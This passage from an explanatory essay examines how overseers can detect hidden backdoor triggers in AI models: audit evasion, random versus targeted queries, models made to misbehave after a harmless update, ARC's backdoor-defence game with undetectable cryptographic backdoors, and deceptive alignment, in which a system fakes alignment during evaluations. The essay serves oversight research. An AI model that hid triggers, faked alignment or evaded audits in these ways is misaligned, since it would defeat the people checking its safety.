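answers. With 1,000 candidates from each group, the same 400 queries and a 95% chance of passing, this comes to 220 changes instead of two. They present the formula as a measure of how much work cheating takes, but their theorem proves only that this many changes are sufficient. A normal approximation suggests that about 80 would already be enough in this example, since the square-root term is a very cautious allowance for sampling error.

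Even 80 changes would make the provider easier to catch. An auditor can include a few "canaries", queries whose true answers they already know, perhaps from the provider's public service. If the provider can't recognise them, five canaries have about a 2.5% chance of catching it when it changes two of 400 answers, and about an 18% chance when it changes 80 of 2,000.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of the gap. For race in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the provider had to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in an oblivious one. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the provider rose from 68% to 90%. However, the allowance for sampling error was larger than the permitted gap in all seven cases, so the researchers could not use the formula as it stood and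 instead counted the changes needed to remove the entire gap. A provider that removed only half, and accepted roughly even odds of passing, would change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit.

The provider knows the full candidate set, and the method also leaves it free to behave differently on other inputs. If the set does not represent ordinary use, a hidden pathway can persist on the inputs the set omits.

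### Mixing random and targeted queries

An overseer who suspects that an opponent has kept triggers out of the targeted region can choose some queries at random. If the random queries resemble ordinary use, the opponent can make them less likely to hit a trigger only by making triggers rarer for users too.

Suppose that ε is 0.001 and that a targeted query hits a trigger with probability 0.2. If the overseer makes one fifth of the queries random, the chance that any one query hits is

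0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1602,

and 18 queries give a 95% chance of a hit. If an opponent moves every trigger out of the targeted region without changing ε, only the random queries can succeed. The chance per query falls to 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, and the overseer needs about 15,000 queries.

| Share of random queries | Queries for 95% detection if the guess is right | If an opponent has emptied the targeted region |
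|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | never |
| One fifth | 18 | about 15,000 |
| Half | 29 | about 6,000 |
| All | 2,995 | 2,995 |

Raising the share of random queries from one fifth to one half adds 11 queries when the guess is right and saves about 9,000 when an opponent has anticipated it. The larger share is clearly better for an overseer who takes the opponent seriously.

An overseer who is confident about the 0.2 figure can do better than any fixed mixture by making 14 targeted queries first and switching to random ones if they all miss. This gives a 95% chance of success within 14 queries if the guess is right and within 3,009 if it is wrong. A fixed mixture is more useful when the overseer does not know how often a good guess should hit, and so cannot tell when to switch to random queries.

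### A pathway that affects no present output

None of these strategies can find a pathway that has no effect yet. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass every possible black-box test and still start to misbehave after one small update on harmless data. Developers often update models after testing them, so a model's safety in use can depend on how it responds to further training.

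The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce the same outputs but respond differently to training. For example, a model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1, so no query can distinguish the two versions. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. If the step subtracts 0.01 times the other weight, the first pair becomes 0.99 and 0.99, and the output falls by about 2%. The second pair becomes 9.999 and 0, and the model outputs zero for every input.

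Bakman and colleagues use the same kind of freedom in a larger network to choose how the model will behave after the update. They prove that, under mild conditions, even unlimited black-box queries cannot certify that a model will stay safe after a given update. In the terms used for random testing, ε is zero for every test distribution until the update.

They also trained two language models to behave safely before an update and badly after it. One of them, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, answered a set of harmful requests safely 95% of the time before a single update on 32 ordinary examples and 9% of the time afterwards. The same update barely affected the original Llama model. After a single update on maths problems instead, the altered model still answered safely 92% of the time, so an overseer who tests a copy by updating it may need to guess what kind of data will trigger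 the change.

Unlike the models in the proof, the altered language models did not give exactly the same answers as the originals before the update, and Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently thorough test might tell them apart. They also do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces such fragile models. An overseer can guard against this failure by testing again after every update. After the update, two harmful requests would have had a 99% chance of exposing the altered Llama model.

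## The backdoor-defence game: a trigger placed by chance or by an opponent

An overseer who cannot find a trigger in advance can still check each input as it arrives and withhold the answer if it looks like a trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) work out when this is possible. They describe a game between an attacker, who puts a backdoor into a model, and a defender, who receives the model with a single input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender has white-box access, and the attacker can rewrite the model directly without having to poison its training data.

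### The moves

The models in the game answer 0 or 1, and the attacker must take them from a fixed class F, such as every setting of the weights in a particular network. The game has five moves:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original model f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored model f* from F. It must answer differently from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of the inputs drawn from D.
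4. A coin toss determines what the defender receives: the original model with a fresh random input, or the backdoored model with x*.
5. The defender accepts the input as ordinary or rejects it as a trigger.

Here ε is an upper limit on the trigger rate. The defender can run the model they received on any number of random inputs but never sees the other model. The attacker knows the defender's method from the start. Guessing wins half the time, so a useful defence has to win more often than that.

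Christiano and colleagues give the defender an input to judge because searching for the trigger can be infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect from the model alone, even with access to its weights. A defender who checks inputs doesn't have to find a trigger, because anyone who wants to use the backdoor has to submit one. But the check has to run on every input, and it doesn't help an overseer decide whether to release the model.

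### Why the attacker must choose the original model first

The attacker chooses f before the random draw and f* after it. If the order is different, defence can be impossible even for a very simple class of functions. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, which each output 1 on one input and 0 on all others. If the inputs are eight-digit numbers, all equally likely, the class contains 100 million functions.

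Suppose the attacker learns that the trigger is 77777777 before choosing f. They can then choose an f that outputs 1 only on 77777777, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random number, such as 31415926. The two functions differ on just two inputs, and the attacker has removed a backdoor that was already in f instead of adding one. If the defender receives f*, their input is 77777777, which gives 0. If they receive f, their input almost certainly gives 0 too. Both functions output 1 on a single random number, so the two cases look the same and no defender can do better than a coin toss.

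Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f before the trigger is drawn. If f outputs 1 only on 31415926 and the trigger is then 77777777, the only function in the class that answers differently on the trigger is the one that outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore reject any input on which the model outputs 1. This defence fails only when a random draw hits the original function's special number, a chance of one in 100 million.

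### VC dimension and the limit on defence

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of models is. A common measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible pattern of answers. Indicator functions have d = 1, because they can output either 0 or 1 on any single number but cannot output 1 on two different numbers. The lender's income cut-offs also have d = 1, since no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. If the class allows any pattern of answers on N inputs, d is N. ARC describes d for neural networks as similar to the number of parameters.

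Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender's confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. Their proof also gives explicit constants. One defence wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, while an attacker can hold any defence to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or to a coin toss if that is higher.

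In this game, the defender benefits when f* rarely differs from f, even though rare differences are harder to find by random search. Reducing ε tenfold also reduces the guaranteed limit on the defender's error tenfold. When ε is low, f* must match f almost everywhere and still differ on an input that the attacker did not choose, and an inflexible class contains few models that can do both.

### Learning the original model and taking a vote

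To win, the defender predicts what the original model would have answered on the given input. They draw a small sample of random inputs, record the received model's answers, and base the prediction only on those answers. They repeat this with fresh samples and reject the input if most of the predictions differ from the received model's answer on it.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's 1994 prediction method learns from m − 1 examples and makes a mistake with probability at most d/m. A larger sample makes the method more accurate but is more likely to include an input on which the attacker changed the answer. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance that a sample includes a changed answer to at most one in five. Changed answers may still make a single prediction wrong, but they rarely make most of the predictions wrong.

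With r votes, the probabilities of error are at most

false alarm: 2d/m

missed trigger: 4d/m + e^(−r/200).

The last term is the chance that changed answers spoil at least a quarter of the votes. Since the coin toss makes the two cases equally likely, the overall error is at most 3d/m plus half of that term.

For d = 1,000 and ε = 10^-6, each vote uses about 200,000 samples, and with enough votes the error is at most about 1.5%. The table also shows the error that an attacker can force on any defender, however much computing power the defender has.

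| Limit on the trigger rate (ε) | Samples per vote | Error of the voting defence, at most | Error an attacker can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 200,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10^-5 | 20,000 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 10^-4 | 2,000 | no useful bound | 5% |
| 10^-3 | 200 | no useful bound | 49.95% |

At ε = 10^-3 the bound on the voting defence gives no guarantee, and the last column shows that no other method can do noticeably better than guessing. The attacker picks 1,000 inputs on which the class allows every pattern of answers, gives 999 of them a probability of 0.001 each, and starts from a random pattern. Changing the answer on the trigger produces another random pattern, which looks as natural as the original.

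In the successful case, 2,000 votes make the last term negligible, but the defender has to run the model 400 million times. If the attacker used the full allowance of 10^-6, about 400 of those runs would return a changed answer. The defender can't recognise any of these answers because they don't have the original model for comparison, but voting works anyway.

An error of 1.5% would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the game, where half of the inputs are triggers. If one input in a million is a trigger and the false-alarm rate is at its limit of 1%, the defender raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

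The guarantee is impractical for large networks. If the VC dimension d equals the number of parameters, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion samples per vote to keep the error bound at 5%. The exact prediction method also takes exponential time. ARC acknowledges that VC bounds are known to be weak for neural networks, but notes that if learning works better in practice than the bounds suggest, a defence that uses learning will too.

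Christiano and colleagues also analyse a cheaper defence that makes only one comparison. The defender picks a model h at random, with probability proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m·|h − f′|),

where f′ is the received model, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two differ, and P is a starting distribution over the class. The defender rejects the input if h and f′ disagree on it. The bound on the error is worse by only a logarithmic factor. Someone could approximate this method by slightly changing the received model's weights, without training anything from scratch, so Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising for catching real backdoors.

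### Backdoors that no efficient defender can detect

The theorem allows the defender unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues also prove that a defender limited to polynomial time can defend any class of models that can be learned efficiently, because the defender can use the efficient learning method in the vote.

Some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. One example is a collection of random-looking functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. Nobody can learn such a function quickly from examples, but the class is easy to defend because an attacker can't find a near copy of the function to use as f*.

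Other classes can't be defended efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into a Boolean circuit, so that the original and backdoored circuits differ only on the trigger. No polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the trigger. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logical operations, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

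Goldwasser and colleagues' result is about a defender who receives no input to judge. In the black-box version, no efficient defender can find an input on which the backdoored model and an ordinary one differ. In the white-box version, no efficient defender can tell the two models apart. Judging inputs can still work against this backdoor. The same researchers showed that averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can neutralise the backdoor if the model's output changes smoothly.

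These results go further than Srivastava's, which applied only to black-box access. An overseer who has the weights therefore has no general guarantee of finding or recognising a trigger. The results do not show that such backdoors are common.

### Reading the structure of a decision tree

For some classes, the defender can avoid both learning and sampling. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, along a path that ends at a leaf giving the output. Christiano and colleagues' defence counts the tests on the given input's path and rejects the input if there are too many.

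Suppose that the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, no path asks about the same bit twice, and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf that comes after k questions receives a share 2^-k of the inputs. A leaf that comes after more than 16 questions therefore receives fewer than one input in 100,000, and all such leaves together receive less than 1%. At least 99% of inputs to the original tree reach a leaf within 16 questions.

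The backdoored tree must differ from the original on the trigger, so it also differs on every input that reaches the same leaves as the trigger in both trees. If the trigger's path has a questions in the original tree and b in the backdoored one, these inputs make up at least 2^-(a+b) of the total. This share can't exceed ε, so for ε below 10^-10, a + b must be at least 34. Since a is almost always 16 or less, b is almost always at least 18. A defender who rejects every path longer than 16 questions will be wrong at most 1% of the time.

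This takes a single run of the tree, compared with hundreds of millions in the voting example. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the model reached its answer. Their proof covers only uniformly distributed inputs, though they suspect that similar methods would work for related classes.

The idea can be hard to extend to Boolean formulas. A defender who looks for a part of the formula that the given input puts into an unusual state can miss the backdoor. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on only one input, which is one in about a trillion when inputs have 40 bits. Yet every part of the formula receives each combination of its inputs at least one eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form reveals the rare condition, but someone has to find the right way to simplify it.

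### Training as the attacker

ARC, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, studies backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately behaves well until it sees clues that training is over. ARC calls an input with such clues a "defection trigger". In the analogy, f is a model that cooperates everywhere, f* is a deceptively aligned model, D is the distribution of training inputs, and x* is a defection trigger.

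In this case the training process takes the attacker's place, because no person plants the trigger. Jacob Hilton of ARC said in an October 2024 talk that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour on the training inputs but don't give good guarantees about the worst case. ARC therefore makes a worst-case assumption about what training might produce.

In the post *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes how training could favour deception without anyone intending it. AI systems already recognise evaluations, and one with the goal of being deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in them. If training happened to push a capable system towards such a goal, the system's good results would reinforce the change. This would be optimization pressure against the overseer, as when developers remove only the failures that testers catch. Christiano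 presents this scenario as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed.

ARC considers the theorem's condition on ε reasonable here, because training would remove bad behaviour that appeared on much more than a 1/d share of inputs. This argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and it is fairly loose. If there are 20 examples per parameter and none shows the behaviour, the trigger rate could still be as high as 0.15/d under the 3/n rule, and the voting bound is useless at that rate. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% would take about 900 clean examples per parameter.

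A larger problem is that a real defection trigger would depend, as ARC acknowledges, on the model's careful reasoning about whether it is still in training, rather than on a random draw. ARC also acknowledges that new models trained from scratch could become deceptive for the same reason as the first. The voters might then agree with the model on the trigger, and the defender would accept the input.

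The classifier that recognises cows by grass shows how this could happen without any deception. New classifiers trained on its answers would probably learn to rely on grass too. They would then give the same answer for a cow on a beach, so the vote would not flag it. Voting detects answers that are unusual for a model of that class, so it can miss a shortcut that ordinary training tends to produce.

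A defence that worked against every possible attacker would also work against any backdoor that training produced. The voting defence works only against attackers whose trigger is chosen at random, so its success does not carry over to deceptive alignment. Likewise, the existence of an undetectable backdoor doesn't mean that training would produce one. ARC describes the difficulty as a choice between leaving the attacker unconstrained, in which case the attacker always wins, and imposing a constraint that may be unrealistic.

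### Would training produce cryptography?

ARC acknowledges that the result about circuits may not apply to trained networks, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction in the proof. But it argues that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers still can't explain how most networks work, so ARC thinks they should treat obfuscation as a potential problem in practice.

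This warning is reasonable but much weaker than the theorem, because the theorem rules out every efficient defender, while a network that nobody can read today may become readable with better tools.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lends some support to the objection. It considers an attacker who can put a secret rule into a model only through the labels of training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise new triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

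Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, an input was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's model on new inputs |
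|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% correct | 85% to 93% correct |
| Secret weights for all 16 numbers | 50% to 51% correct | 48% to 51% correct |

These results come from training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would be right half the time. On the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Gradient-based training failed to learn even a small cryptographic-style rule from direct examples, which makes it less likely that training would produce one by accident.

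The result doesn't solve the overseer's problem, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers. In another test, a trigger was any text that contained all of a set of secret strings. The defender had to find likely triggers by trigger inversion and label them using the backdoored model's behaviour. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most attempts did not succeed within 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training, and every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method it doesn't cover.

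A capable model might not need to learn a cryptographic rule from labels. Alignment researchers have discussed the example of a model that behaves well until a prompt contains the prime factors of a published number that nobody has factorised. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers couldn't produce the trigger without factorising the number. The weights would contain only the ability to multiply and a policy of behaving well until the right factors appear.

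### Watching the model during training

The overseer of a training run has information about how the model came to be, which the defender in the game lacks. ARC compares this information to the secret key on which the undetectable backdoor in a circuit depends. A defender who had the key could easily recognise the trigger. A developer has the training data and can save the model at every stage, so it may be possible to detect deceptive alignment even in an obfuscated network. In the 2024 talk, Hilton advised looking at the training data and at the model during training to see when something like a backdoor appears.

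ARC proposes a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, but it has not proved that this would make defence feasible. With a key, the defender can test for the trigger directly, whereas the record of a training run consists of an enormous number of small changes to the weights, and the overseer still has to work out which ones matter.

In its more recent plans, ARC aims to do this automatically. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers describes monitoring training to detect structure as it enters the model, then using that structure to estimate how the model will behave on a given distribution of inputs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations for a network's behaviour during training and using them to predict how it will generalise. For example, an explanation of why a model is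 accurate in training might show that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained.

The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
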